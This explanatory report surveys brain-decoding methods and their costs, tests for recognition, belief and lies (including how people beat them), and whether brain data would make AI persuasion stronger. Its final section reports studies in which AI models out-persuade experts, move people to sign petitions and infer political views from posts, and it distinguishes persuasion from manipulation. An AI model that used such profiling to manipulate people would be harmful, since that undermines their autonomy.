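These figures describe typical set-ups, and Yang and colleagues warn that voxel size and sensor spacing are not the same as accuracy in locating activity. For MEG, *Neuro‐XR Primer* gives 3–5 millimetres, while *Brain decoding* (2023), a study of image reconstruction from MEG, gives about a centimetre. The lower figure may apply to locating one strong source, which is easier than separating the many overlapping sources in a decoder's input.

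### Cost and what each device has decoded

Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity*, compared four types of device on the same task. They combined eight public datasets from 84 people who looked at pictures and tested decoders on responses to single viewings. With similar amounts of training data, the more precise devices generally did better. Neural networks improved on simple linear decoders mainly for the noisiest devices.

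The team also estimated what an hour of recording costs, from published prices. The hourly figures in this table are theirs.

| Device | Cost | Portability | Availability | Best content decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, 7 tesla | $1,093 an hour | Fixed | Far rarer than 3 tesla | Photographs |
| fMRI, 3 tesla | $935 an hour | Fixed | Tens of thousands of sites | Gist of heard stories |
| Conventional MEG | $550 an hour | Fixed, in a shielded room | Few sites worldwide | Typed sentences |
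| Wearable MEG | Shielded room from about $150,000, plus sensors | Wearable, but usually in a shielded room | Research groups | Letters chosen by gaze |
| EEG | $263 an hour, or about $2,200 for a consumer headset | Wearable | Common in hospitals and on sale to consumers | Letters chosen by gaze, some picture content |
| Near-infrared light | Varies with the number of sensors | Wearable | Mostly research groups | Items from a known set |
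| Ultrasound | Experimental | Small probe, but needs an opening in the skull | A few research groups | Finger movements |
| Implant | Surgery and a trial device | Some fully implanted, others wired to a computer | Trial participants | Attempted speech |

Recording methods differ far more in cost per response than in cost per hour. Researchers using fMRI have to leave several seconds between pictures or separate the overlapping blood responses, whereas participants in one EEG dataset saw ten pictures a second. Dividing each dataset's estimated cost by its number of responses gives about $1.46 for 7-tesla fMRI, 26 cents for MEG and one cent for that EEG dataset.

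More data can therefore make up for some of the noise in cheap recordings. But Banville and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, as it does for Brain2Qwerty, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the data by the same factor. They saw no plateau in the amounts they tested, and more data from the same person helped far more than data from additional people.

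### Decoding a picture during the scan

The best fMRI reconstructions come from analyses that take hours or days and use recordings made after the moment being decoded. In July 2026, a Princeton-led team showed how much accuracy drops when decoding has to finish while the person is still in the scanner.

The only participant was one of the study's authors, a healthy 23-year-old man. The researchers used a 3-tesla scanner and a simplified version of MindEye2. They had trained the model on scans of seven volunteers from the Natural Scenes Dataset, then adapted it with about an hour of the participant's own scans. In a second session, he saw each picture for three seconds, with one second between pictures. The decoder had to pick the right picture from 50, so chance accuracy was 2%.

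The team decoded pictures live during this session, then simulated several versions of the real-time analysis on the recordings to compare them:

| Analysis | Time after the picture appeared | Right picture from 50 | Bits per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | About a day | 76% | 3.5 |
| End of run | 2.7 minutes | 66% | 2.8 |
| Slow real-time | 36 seconds | 58% | 2.3 |
| Fast real-time | 14.5 seconds | 36% | 1.1 |

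The last column converts accuracy into information with a standard formula, where N is the number of candidates and P is the share of correct answers:

B = log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

The first term is the information needed to identify one of N equally likely pictures, which is 5.6 bits for 50 pictures. The other two terms are negative and account for the decoder's errors. At 76% accuracy, they subtract 2.1 bits and leave 3.5, equivalent to narrowing 50 pictures to four or five. At 36%, they leave 1.1 bits, equivalent to narrowing 50 pictures to about 23. Between the offline and fastest settings, accuracy falls by roughly half and information by more than two-thirds.

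The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly over the 49 wrong pictures, and it counts only the decoder's first choice, although the full ranking contains more information. With two candidates, the fast setting was right 90.6% of the time, so on average about five wrong pictures ranked above the right one. If the decoder had ranked the pictures at random whenever its first choice was wrong, the average would be about 16.

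The scores are imprecise because they come from one participant and 50 test pictures. The 36% score is 18 correct answers, and the small number of pictures alone gives it an uncertainty range of about 24% to 50%. The slow and end-of-run settings differ by only four correct answers. The overall drop, from 38 correct answers offline to 18 at the fastest setting, is much clearer.

### Where the 15 seconds go

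In the fast setting, the computer waits 7.9 seconds for the blood response, and in early tests a shorter wait was not enough for decoding. Drawing the reconstruction takes another 4.6 seconds, and everything else takes 2.3 seconds. Picking a picture from a list doesn't require a drawing, so it could take about ten seconds. In *Reading Minds (Almost)*, an article from Princeton's AI laboratory, d'Oleire Uquillas attributes most of the delay to biology rather than computing.

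The loss of accuracy also depends on the experiment's design. A new picture appeared every four seconds, so the blood responses overlapped, and later scans helped the software separate them. Most of this benefit came within 30 seconds. Longer gaps between pictures would probably improve the fast results, but the person would see fewer pictures in an hour.

Although each answer arrives late, the system can still decode a picture every four seconds, or about 17 bits a minute in the fast setting. The delay would make conversation awkward, but the system could suit neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by seeing a measure of it. Earlier neurofeedback studies reported learning with delays of 20 to 40 seconds.

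The study also suggests that identifying pictures does not require a 7-tesla scanner. Offline, the same method scored 78% on single viewings from a Natural Scenes Dataset volunteer scanned at 7 tesla, compared with the author's 76% at 3 tesla. The 7-tesla reconstructions matched the originals better, with a pixel correlation of 0.228 compared with 0.101. But the scans came from different people, and the 7-tesla subject, volunteer 1, is unusually easy to decode. The team estimates that tens of thousands of sites have a 3-tesla scanner, so access to one is less of an obstacle than the hour of cooperation needed for calibration.

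### MEG that people can wear

A conventional MEG machine cools its sensors to about −269 °C, and the insulation keeps them several centimetres from the scalp. The sensors sit in a rigid helmet, which most sites have in only one size. According to SRI's *Quantum magnetic field sensing*, the most precise machines have traditionally cost millions of dollars.

Wearable MEG uses optically pumped magnetometers, which use light to measure how a magnetic field affects atoms in a small cell of vapour. Unlike the sensors in conventional MEG scanners, they need no extreme cooling and can sit within millimetres of the scalp. In early work, people wore them while nodding, stretching, drinking and playing a ball game inside a shielded room.

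Being closer helps most with fine detail. If r is the distance from the centre of the head, and l is a number that increases as a magnetic pattern gets finer, the pattern's strength falls in proportion to

r^−(l+2)

Moving a sensor from 12 centimetres to 10 would make a broad pattern with l = 1 about 1.7 times stronger, and a fine one with l = 6 about 4.3 times stronger. But the new sensors are noisier, which cancels some of the gain.

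*Enhanced Neural Decoding With Optically Pumped Magnetometer MEG Using Multivariate Pattern Analysis* (Liang, Bezsudnova and colleagues, 2026) compares wearable and conventional MEG in nine people. The participants saw 48 objects as pictures and as written words, and a classifier used the recordings to tell pairs of objects apart. Its performance is reported as the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With the same number of sensors, the wearable system improved the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.03. For words, it also outperformed the full conventional array. Adding sensors beyond about 40 did little to improve either system.

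These results suggest that wearable MEG can match conventional MEG with fewer sensors, but the content decoded with it so far is simple. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) describes a speller that reached 97.7% accuracy, about as good as the best EEG spellers. Its letters flicker on a screen, and the brain's visual response shows which one the person is looking at, so the speller detects a deliberate choice rather than a word in the person's mind. The system in *Decoding Motor States from Phase–Amplitude Coupling Measured by OPM-MEG* distinguished rest, imagined movement and actual movement with a balanced accuracy of 86%, where chance was 50%.

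In *Optimal sensor set for MEG-based spontaneous and intended speech decoding*, Alba Diaz, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used conventional recordings to work out which sensors a wearable speech decoder would need. Seven people said "yes" or "no" aloud whenever they chose, and classifiers tried to identify the word from brain activity during speech or just before it. An average of seven or eight well-chosen sensors did about as well as more than 200, so a cheap, light helmet might be enough for this task. However, even a perfect yes-or-no decoder would provide at most one bit per answer. Because the participants were about to speak, the activity before speech could also reflect preparation to move the mouth.

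### Getting MEG out of the shielded room

Wearable MEG sensors must detect the brain's tiny magnetic fields against much stronger ones from the Earth, nearby electronics and passing lifts. Qin and colleagues call controlling this background the most stringent constraint on wearable MEG. QuSpin's *a small low cost magnetically shielded room* gives a price of about $1 million for a traditional shielded room and $150,000 for one the size of a phone booth. QuSpin makes the sensors, so it has an interest in making wearable MEG look affordable.

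The need for a shielded room is an engineering limit that researchers have begun to overcome. Qin and colleagues cite two recent studies that recorded brain activity without one. One used magnetic coils and on-scalp sensors in an ordinary office to track activity in motor cortex while people used a smartphone. Recording the whole head for long periods in everyday surroundings remains a goal.

Diamond-based sensors might eventually need no shielding. Alba Diaz and colleagues cite a recent one that works at room temperature, but its noise level is more than 900 times that of a typical optically pumped sensor.

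### Consumer EEG headsets

Consumer headsets can pick up some information about what a person is seeing, as well as attention and drowsiness. *Alljoined-1.6M* (2025) used a 32-channel headset that costs about $2,200, roughly 1/27 the price of a research system, to record 20 people looking at pictures. It decoded some information about the pictures from these recordings.

The result took 1.6 million trials, about 80,000 per person, and the researchers knew exactly when each picture appeared. EEG image decoders often average many responses to the same picture, up to 80 in one study that the Princeton team cites. Someone wearing a headset at home sees most things once, and nobody records when, so the result does not show that a headset could decode what people see in daily life.

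Simple commands are closer to practical use. *NeuroPath* (2026) describes a decoder of imagined movements for a consumer headset. The headset's smallest measurable voltage step is 510 nanovolts, compared with 0.39 nanovolts for the best medical equipment. The researchers partly made up for the poor hardware by training the decoder on medical-grade recordings before adapting it to the headset. Volunteers still had to sit facing a screen and imagine a movement on cue, and the decoder used four seconds of signal for each attempt.

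Language is much harder to decode. The EEG-to-text models that scored as well on noise as on real EEG used recordings from research equipment, so cheap headsets do not explain the weak evidence for decoding sentences from EEG.

### Near-infrared light and ultrasound

Near-infrared devices are wearable and quiet, but their light reaches only the outer part of the brain and passes through the scalp's blood supply. Extra detectors placed close to the light source can help estimate and remove the scalp's contribution to the signal. Yang and colleagues report that researchers have used these devices to distinguish concepts and to match recordings to the stimulus a person was experiencing. Researchers have also tried to generate sentences from such recordings, but they gave cues to the decoder, which makes it harder to tell how much of the sentences came from the brain.

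Ultrasound offers much finer detail. The device sends rapid pulses into the brain, filters out echoes from stationary tissue and uses the remaining echoes to measure local blood volume. The skull is the main obstacle. Researchers have decoded finger movements from single attempts, but only in people who had part of their skull replaced with material that lets ultrasound through. One group recorded through such a window over more than 20 months. The probe doesn't have to touch the brain, but the window requires surgery.

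Surgeons have also used ultrasound during brain operations to map areas that respond to language, and the maps overlapped with those from fMRI and electrical stimulation. These maps show which areas become active during speech, but Yang and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that ultrasound can be used to decode the words.

The evidence for ultrasound through an intact skull is weaker still. A 2026 study of 13 people measured how blood flow changed when they held their breath. Holding the breath changes blood flow across the brain, so it is a useful test of the equipment, but it provides no information about what a person is thinking. A company that promises to decode speech or thoughts this way is therefore setting a goal well beyond the published human results.

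### What implant companies have shown

Implant companies are further ahead because they can build on academic trials that have decoded speech. Neuralink and Paradromics have demonstrated speech decoding in people, but neither has released enough detail to show that its device matches the UC Davis system in daily use.

Wires through the skin, signal drift and electrode spacing are engineering limits on implants. Yang and colleagues describe a study in which dense grids of 128 or 256 contacts on the surface of the brain improved the decoding of made-up words in four patients.

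Denser grids do not extend an implant's coverage, however. Recording from other areas would take electrodes in more places, and usually more surgery.

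## Decoding intentions, recognition and beliefs

Even a device that recorded every neuron would capture only the brain's activity during the recording. That is enough to decode a picture someone is looking at or a word they are trying to say. Most beliefs are harder to decode, because people hold them for years and seldom think about them.

### What counts as a belief

To believe something is to take it to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that this does not require reflection, so believing there is a mug on the desk counts. A belief is occurrent while the person is thinking about it and standing the rest of the time. Nearly all of a person's beliefs are standing at any moment, but they still shape what the person does. An engineer who doubts a bridge is safe will take another route home even while thinking about dinner.

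Philosophers disagree about what a standing belief is. Representationalists think it is an item stored in the mind, perhaps like a sentence or part of a map, which the person can retrieve and use. Dispositionalists think it is a set of tendencies, such as agreeing with a statement when asked, being surprised if it turns out false, and acting as if it were true.

If representationalists are right, the brain contains something specific for a decoder to find. It could still be difficult to find if, as some of them think, people keep several copies of a belief in separate "fragments" of memory. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, changing a belief in one fragment doesn't necessarily change related beliefs in another. If dispositionalists are right, there may be no single item to find, and a decoder would have to predict how the person would react in many different situations.

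### Why beliefs are harder to decode than pictures

A standing belief may produce no activity of its own while the person is thinking about something else, so a brain recording may contain no trace of it.

Beliefs also have unlimited, structured contents. Anyone who can think "Anna believes that Ben did not take the money" can also think "Ben believes that Anna did not take the money". The two sentences contain the same words, and many embeddings would place them close together. This matters little if a decoder only has to recover the topic, but a decoder of beliefs would confuse the two claims. The decoder would also have to identify the person's attitude, because someone can believe, doubt, hope or fear the same thing.

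Training labels are also a problem, because they usually come from what people say they believe, and people can lie or be sincerely wrong about themselves. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) discusses someone who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but often acts as if they were not. A decoder trained on this person's answers would learn to predict those answers, which may differ from the belief that guides the person's behaviour.

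Behaviour can sometimes provide better labels. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (2025) tracked monkeys' "belief" about which of two tasks they were supposed to do. The researchers trained a classifier on neural activity from late in each block of trials, when the animals' high accuracy showed they had worked out the task. They applied it to earlier trials, using activity from before each picture appeared. This method avoids self-report, but it depends on having only two possible beliefs and many trials in which the animal acts on one of them.

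### Asking a question and reading the reaction

Instead of searching for a dormant belief, a system might be able to show the person a statement, such as "The bridge is safe", and decode the reaction. Memory researchers do something similar. *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states* (2024) describes an experiment in which people kept colours in mind while researchers presented an "impulse" stimulus and looked for the colours in the brain's response.

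Asking a question can make a standing belief occurrent, and it also supplies the content. The decoder then only has to detect a yes or a no. But somebody has to think of the right statement first, and each answer provides little information. Picking out one of 1,000 equally likely beliefs takes about ten bits, or ten perfect yes-or-no answers. If the decoder is right 80% of the time, each answer provides at most

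1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits

so the system would need at least 36 answers on average, even with well-chosen questions and independent errors. That might fit into one session, but the list of 1,000 would have to include the right belief.

A question can also create the judgement that the decoder detects. You have probably never considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States, but you would reject the idea at once. Some psychologists argue that people briefly accept every statement they understand, and reject false ones only afterwards, with effort. If so, brain activity just after someone reads a statement could resemble belief even when the person is about to reject it. Asking a question also reveals what the questioner wants to know, which gives the person a chance to hide the answer.

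### Intentions just before an action

Simple intentions are easier to study than beliefs because the action that follows provides a label. In 2008, Soon, Brass and colleagues reported in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* that they could predict a choice before people were aware of making it. Volunteers in an fMRI scanner pressed a button with the left or right index finger whenever they liked, then reported when they had decided.

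A classifier predicted the choice from activity at the very front of the brain up to seven seconds before the reported decision. The team's figure of ten seconds also accounts for the delay in the blood response. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* gives the accuracy as 55–60%, compared with 50% for chance. Even 60% accuracy provides only about 0.03 bits of information per choice.

In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, Bode, He and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner, focusing on the same region. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes a later version in which people chose between two arithmetic operations, and the researchers could again predict the choice a few seconds in advance. The method therefore extends to some choices that are not about movement.

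The early signal may reflect a leaning rather than a decision. Someone who has just pressed left twice might be inclined to press right, and a classifier could detect this before the person had decided. John-Dylan Haynes, who led the research, said in a press release published by the German science news service idw that the team did not know where the brain makes the final decision or whether a person could still reverse it.

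Implants can detect intentions closer to the time of action. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* (2025) describes Nancy Smith, a paralysed woman who played an on-screen piano through electrodes in her brain, some of them in the posterior parietal cortex, which is involved in planning. Hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to play, the system detected her intention, and she said it felt as if the keys pressed themselves. In another test by the same group, some parietal neurons became active when a person playing blackjack decided whether to take another card.

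Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) report in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* that activity in this area coincides with the moment a person feels the intention to move. Motor cortex may therefore give less advance warning than areas involved in planning.

All these intentions concern actions to be taken within seconds, usually chosen from a short list. A plan to resign next month is more like a standing belief, since the person can hold it while asleep or busy with something else. None of these experiments tested such a plan.

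### Recognising a face or a detail of a crime

In a recognition test, researchers show a person something and use the brain's reaction to judge whether the person recognizes it. *Evidence of memory from brain data* (Murphy and Rissman, 2020) reviews this research, including several studies that Rissman led.

In a 2010 study, people looked at 200 faces for four seconds each. About an hour later, in an fMRI scanner, they saw these faces mixed with 200 new ones and said which they recognised. They were right about 70% of the time. In a 2016 study, people wore cameras for three weeks, then judged whether short sequences of photographs came from their own lives or someone else's. Each classifier in the table chose between two answers, so chance was about 50%.

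| What the classifier had to tell apart | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Old and new faces, when the person judged correctly | 83% |
| The same, counting only its most confident answers | 95% |
| Old and new faces, when the person judged wrongly | Near chance |
| Old and new faces, when the person tried to hide the truth | Chance |
| The person's own photographs and someone else's | 91% |
| Events recalled in detail and events that only felt familiar | 72% |

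The third row shows that the classifier followed what people believed, even when they were mistaken. This is a serious problem for a court that wants to know whether a witness really saw a face, but it is more encouraging for belief decoding. The classifier also worked on single trials and on people whose data it had not been trained on. Familiarity therefore seems to produce a fairly similar signal across people, unlike the detailed patterns that image decoders have to learn for each person.

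The fourth row comes from a follow-up study of concealment. The researchers told people to treat familiar faces as new, and to make new faces feel familiar by thinking of someone who looked similar. This strategy reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

Familiarity also does not show how someone learned a fact. In a 2015 fMRI study, one group planned and carried out a mock theft, a second planned it but did not carry it out, and a third only read some of the details. A classifier could detect whether someone knew the details, but it could not reliably distinguish the three groups. Murphy and Rissman add that nobody has tried to detect a person's past intentions or beliefs directly. Evidence that a defendant had seen bullets in a gun might suggest that they knew it was loaded, but this would be an inference from a memory, not a recording of the belief.

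### Recognition tests with EEG

Most EEG tests measure the P300, a rise in voltage that begins at least 300 milliseconds after someone notices something rare and meaningful. In a concealed information test, an examiner might show the murder weapon among several similar objects. Only someone who knows which weapon the killer used should respond to it more strongly than to the others. EEG is so noisy that a reliable measurement typically takes several hundred presentations.

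Laboratory studies often report accuracy above 90%. In one, 24 people wore cameras for four hours, and the next day the researchers showed them words for everyday activities. For half of them, the words included things they had done, such as going to a grocery store. The test correctly sorted all 24 people into those who had seen words from their own day and those who had not. The result is impressive for ordinary memories, but with so few people, the true accuracy could be as low as about 86%.

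People can beat the older version of this test by giving the irrelevant items a secret meaning, for example by silently saying their own name whenever a particular item appears. The examiner then sees a strong response to several items instead of one. *The effect of mental countermeasures* (2022) describes a newer version that separates recognising the detail from a second task, so the two do not compete for attention. Murphy and Rissman report that this version still caught more than 80% of "guilty" people trained in a strategy for beating it.

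Another approach is to leave people no time to react. In *Countering Countermeasures*, Bowman, Filetti and colleagues (2014) presented items so quickly that people could barely see unfamiliar ones. In principle, people notice only meaningful items, such as their own name, and cannot choose which of the others to respond to.

Neither method protects an innocent person who has learned the details of the crime from the news or the police. In one mock-crime study, people who knew what the thief was supposed to steal were almost indistinguishable from those who had stolen it. A guilty person may also never have noticed the detail being tested, so a negative result does not prove innocence.

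Police in some countries use concealed information tests. Japan carries out about 5,000 a year, according to *Eye see through you! Eye tracking unmasks concealed face recognition despite countermeasures*. These tests measure bodily responses such as sweating, not brain activity. In 2008, an Indian court convicted a woman of murder partly on the basis of an EEG test that supposedly detected "experiential knowledge" of the crime. She sat silently while the EEG recorded her responses to statements such as "I got arsenic from the shop".

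Implants may be able to recover more specific memories. In *Reading specific memories from human neurons before and after sleep*, Ding, Dunn and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons while people watched an audiovisual episode once. A model trained on each person's recordings could predict when that person later recalled particular people or places from the episode. The decoder does more than detect familiarity, but it can only detect concepts it was trained on from that episode.

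### Lie detection and how people defeat it

A working lie detector would detect beliefs indirectly. If it showed that someone was lying when they said "The bridge is safe", it would also show that they did not believe it. Most fMRI lie detectors measure signs of the effort of lying, not the belief itself. According to *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* (2024), they are based on the assumption that the truth comes to mind first and that suppressing it takes extra effort, which increases activity in some brain areas.

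Studies of lie detection from brain recordings often claim accuracy of 90% or more, according to *Integrating Brain Science and Law*, and some companies have sold the method commercially. Unaided people judge lies correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance (*Deceptively simple*). But the high scores come from controlled experiments with relaxed, willing volunteers. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* also reports that even similar experiments have found partly different brain areas becoming more active.

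The main weakness follows from how the test works. It compares activity during the suspicious answer with activity during an answer known to be true:

D = A_suspicious − A_control

Suppose activity in a brain area is 100 when a person tells the truth and 110 when they lie, a difference of 10. If the person does mental arithmetic while giving truthful answers to the control questions, that activity might rise from 100 to 108, reducing the difference to 2. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* warns that this could greatly weaken the test. A well-rehearsed lie might also reduce the difference, because it takes less effort to tell and so might lower brain activity during the lie.

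Stress can cause the opposite error. An innocent suspect who senses that the questioner expects them to be guilty may react more strongly to the important questions. Even a perfect lie detector would miss a false statement that the person sincerely believed, since they would not be lying.

### Believing or disbelieving a statement

Some researchers have tried to detect belief directly. In *Single trial decoding of belief decision making from EEG and fMRI data*, Douglas, Lau and colleagues (2013) showed each participant about 180 statements on subjects including mathematics, geography, religion, ethics and the participant's own life. Participants pressed a key to say whether they believed each statement, and the researchers used classifiers to try to predict the answer from brain activity.

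Four fMRI classifiers averaged 80–91% accuracy at distinguishing belief from disbelief, and four EEG classifiers averaged 86–93%. In the EEG experiment, participants believed 45.6% of the statements, so always guessing "disbelief" would have been correct about 54% of the time. The researchers varied which key meant "believe", so the classifiers could not succeed just by detecting which finger a person was about to use.

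These are high scores for single answers, but some of the accuracy may have come from differences in processing speed rather than from belief itself. In the EEG data, the most informative moment came about 0.6 seconds earlier for belief than for disbelief, perhaps because people processed statements they agreed with faster.

The way the fMRI data were split may also have made the test easier. Participants answered so quickly that the blood responses to neighbouring statements overlapped, and the team kept only answers that came next to another of the same kind. Because it then split the data at random into training and test sets, two overlapping responses with the same label could have ended up in different sets. The team also fitted each classifier to the person it was tested on, and labelled the data on the assumption that people had answered honestly.

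Belief is also easy to confuse with certainty. Bruns, Scholz and colleagues (2025), in *Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief*, make this criticism of the 2008 study that introduced the statement task. They scanned 27 people who judged whether words such as "lazy" described themselves, someone close to them or the former German chancellor Angela Merkel. After each judgement, participants rated how certain they were.

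On average, participants were 75% certain when they judged a statement true and 70% certain when they judged it false. A decoder that detected only certainty could therefore do slightly better than chance at detecting belief. In an earlier study by the same group, belief and uncertainty were associated with different parts of the prefrontal cortex, and uncertainty had the stronger effect. This suggests that researchers could separate the two, but both studies looked for average differences across people and did not try to decode individual answers.

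*The Neural Correlates of Religious and Nonreligious Belief* (2009) reports that the difference between belief and disbelief appears to "transcend content". This could make a decoder more useful, because it might work on statements outside its training data. But a signal that is the same for "God exists" and "Paris is in France" cannot reveal which of the two someone believes. The decoder can only detect whether someone believes the statement they are asked about.

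Newer decoders can recover some personal reactions. *Neural Decoding as Cognitive Inference* (Guo, Jing and colleagues, October 2026) analysed fMRI recordings of 30 people who watched the same films and rated how happy, sad, afraid, disgusted or engaged they felt. The decoder's predictions still correlated with each person's ratings after the team removed the part of the response that everyone shared, so the decoder must have picked up something about the viewer as well as the film.

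Among 17 people with complete ratings, those with more similar brain representations also gave more similar ratings, but the correlation was a modest 0.31, which accounts for about 10% of the variation between pairs of people. In a separate test with wearable MEG, the decoder identified the category of an imagined sentence 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The team did not test beliefs. A person's sadness during a film could be a clue to what they think about its subject, but people can feel the same sadness for different reasons.

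### Political orientation and the difference between groups and individuals

Several studies have linked political orientation to brain structure and activity. *Political Orientations Are Correlated with Brain Structure in Young Adults* (Kanai, Feilden and colleagues, 2011) found, in two separate groups, that more liberal people tended to have more grey matter in the anterior cingulate cortex, while more conservative people tended to have a larger right amygdala. *Intrinsic functional connectivity of blue and red brains* (2020) reports differences related to political orientation in how activity in some brain areas rises and falls together at rest.

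A reliable difference between groups can be almost useless for judging one person. Suppose a brain measure follows a bell curve in both liberals and conservatives, and the averages differ by half a standard deviation. With 100 people in each group, this difference would usually be highly statistically significant. But the curves would overlap so much that the best cut-off would classify only about 60% of people correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

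Combining many measures can improve decoding. *Functional connectivity signatures of political ideology* describes neural networks trained on fMRI recordings of 174 young adults in Ohio doing nine standard tasks. The networks used the connections between brain areas to distinguish liberals from conservatives, with what the researchers describe as high accuracy. Tasks involving memory retrieval, empathy and monetary rewards were especially informative, although none of the nine was designed to study politics.

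This is evidence about individuals, not just group averages. It also suggests that a scan made for another purpose could reveal something about a person's politics. But the networks may have relied partly on characteristics that tend to go with political views, such as religious upbringing or personality, and they might do worse in a country with different political divisions.

"Conservative" also summarises many beliefs, and two conservatives can disagree about tariffs, abortion or a particular candidate. Predicting the label helps us guess some of a person's beliefs, as knowing where they live would, but it does not decode any of them.

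### Why tests for rare beliefs raise so many false alarms

Laboratory tests usually include similar numbers of believed and disbelieved statements, or of familiar and unfamiliar faces. A real search might be for a belief that few people hold. Suppose 5% of people hold a belief, and a test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. It therefore correctly flags 80% of those who hold the belief and correctly clears 80% of those who do not. In a group of 1,000 people, the expected results are:

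| Result | Hold the belief | Do not hold it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Negative | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 positive results are correct, or about 17%. In general, if b is the share of people who hold the belief, the chance that a positive result is correct is

(sensitivity × b) / [sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)]

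If half the group held the belief, as in a typical experiment, 80% of the same test's positive results would be correct. If 5% held it, raising both sensitivity and specificity to 95% would make only half the positive results correct. For 90% of them to be correct at that 5% rate, a test with 80% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

A positive result still raises the probability that someone holds the belief from 5% to 17%. That could help decide whom to ask further questions, but it would be a poor basis for punishing anyone.

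Repeating the test helps if the errors are independent. Someone who tested positive twice would then have a 46% chance of holding the belief. But many errors would probably recur. An innocent person who had read about a crime would recognise the weapon every time, and someone who felt anxious about a question might still feel anxious the second time.

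## What brain data would add to attempts to influence a person

A brain test that is too unreliable for a court could still help someone decide what to say to a voter or a customer, because they have much less to lose from a wrong guess. But the test would be useful only if it revealed something they couldn't learn more cheaply from what the voter or customer writes, says and clicks on.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. Most experiments so far test persuasion, but knowing more about a person could help with either.

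### What people already reveal in writing

Language models can infer political views from posts that aren't about politics. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,511 Debate.org users who called themselves Republicans or Democrats, and on about 2,000 Reddit users. The table shows results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as F1 scores averaged over the two parties. Guessing gives about 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

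| What the model used | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| A single text | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| A user's non-political texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| A user's political texts | 0.750 | 0.829 |

For the last two rows, the team counted only the texts the model was most confident about. On Debate.org, posts about religion were almost as revealing as posts about politics, with a score of 0.742, while posts about sport and music revealed less. The Reddit users were active in partisan forums whose members consistently upvoted them, so an average voter would probably be harder to classify, but GPT-4o is well behind current models.

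Brain scans, like online posts, can help distinguish liberals from conservatives, but they require a scanner and a willing participant, whereas the posts are already available. Brain data might be more useful for people who write little or hide their views, but people can sometimes defeat a brain test, as volunteers did when they tried to hide that they recognised a face.

### How persuasive AI models already are

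*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with professional canvassers, champion debaters and other people in 18,978 conversations. The models were reliably more persuasive than the experts, by about five points according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). The models also raised nearly three times as much money for Save the Children as canvassers from a fundraising firm did. Their advantage seems to come from supplying more information quickly. After coaching, the experts could tie with a model limited to human writing speed and message length.

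Conversations with AI can also change what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 UK adults for *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Some of them talked for about seven minutes with a model that encouraged them to sign a real petition. In the first experiment, this group was 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had a neutral conversation, and in the second it was 19.7 points more likely.

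The versions of the conversation that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, though with so few versions a moderate relationship remains possible. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. Knowing someone's view would therefore help a campaigner decide whether to convince or mobilise them, but the researchers learned these views by asking people.

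The eight approaches in the second experiment raised signing by 16.2 to 23.7 points. If brain data only helped a model pick the best of them, the gain would be at most 7.5 points on average, unless people differ a lot in which approach works on them.

The researchers paid their participants, and Tadepalli argues that there is no evidence yet of comparable persuasion outside such studies. The main obstacle may be getting people's attention, which would be harder if they also had to wear a brain sensor.

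### How much personal information helps

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence that personal information makes AI more persuasive. Their 900 participants debated either GPT-4 or another person. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 with personal information had a success rate of 64.4% and 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human had. These look like the same result expressed in two ways, because odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 64.4%. The human in this comparison had no personal information, so the result combines the effect of the information with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4.

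*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a much larger study, isolated the effect of giving a model information about the person. It covered 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 people. The simplest form of personalisation gave the model the person's initial opinion on a 100-point scale and their explanation of it. Two other methods also used facts such as age and party affiliation. Personalisation made the models more persuasive, but the gains were small compared with those from larger models and additional training. A prompt that told the model to provide information was 27% more persuasive than a basic prompt and moved opinions by 10.6 points.

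The model already had roughly the information a perfect belief decoder would provide on the issue, and this made it only slightly more persuasive. That is strong evidence that decoding beliefs would not make persuasion much more effective. Brain data would have to contribute something else, such as a view the person would not admit to or a reaction in the middle of the conversation.

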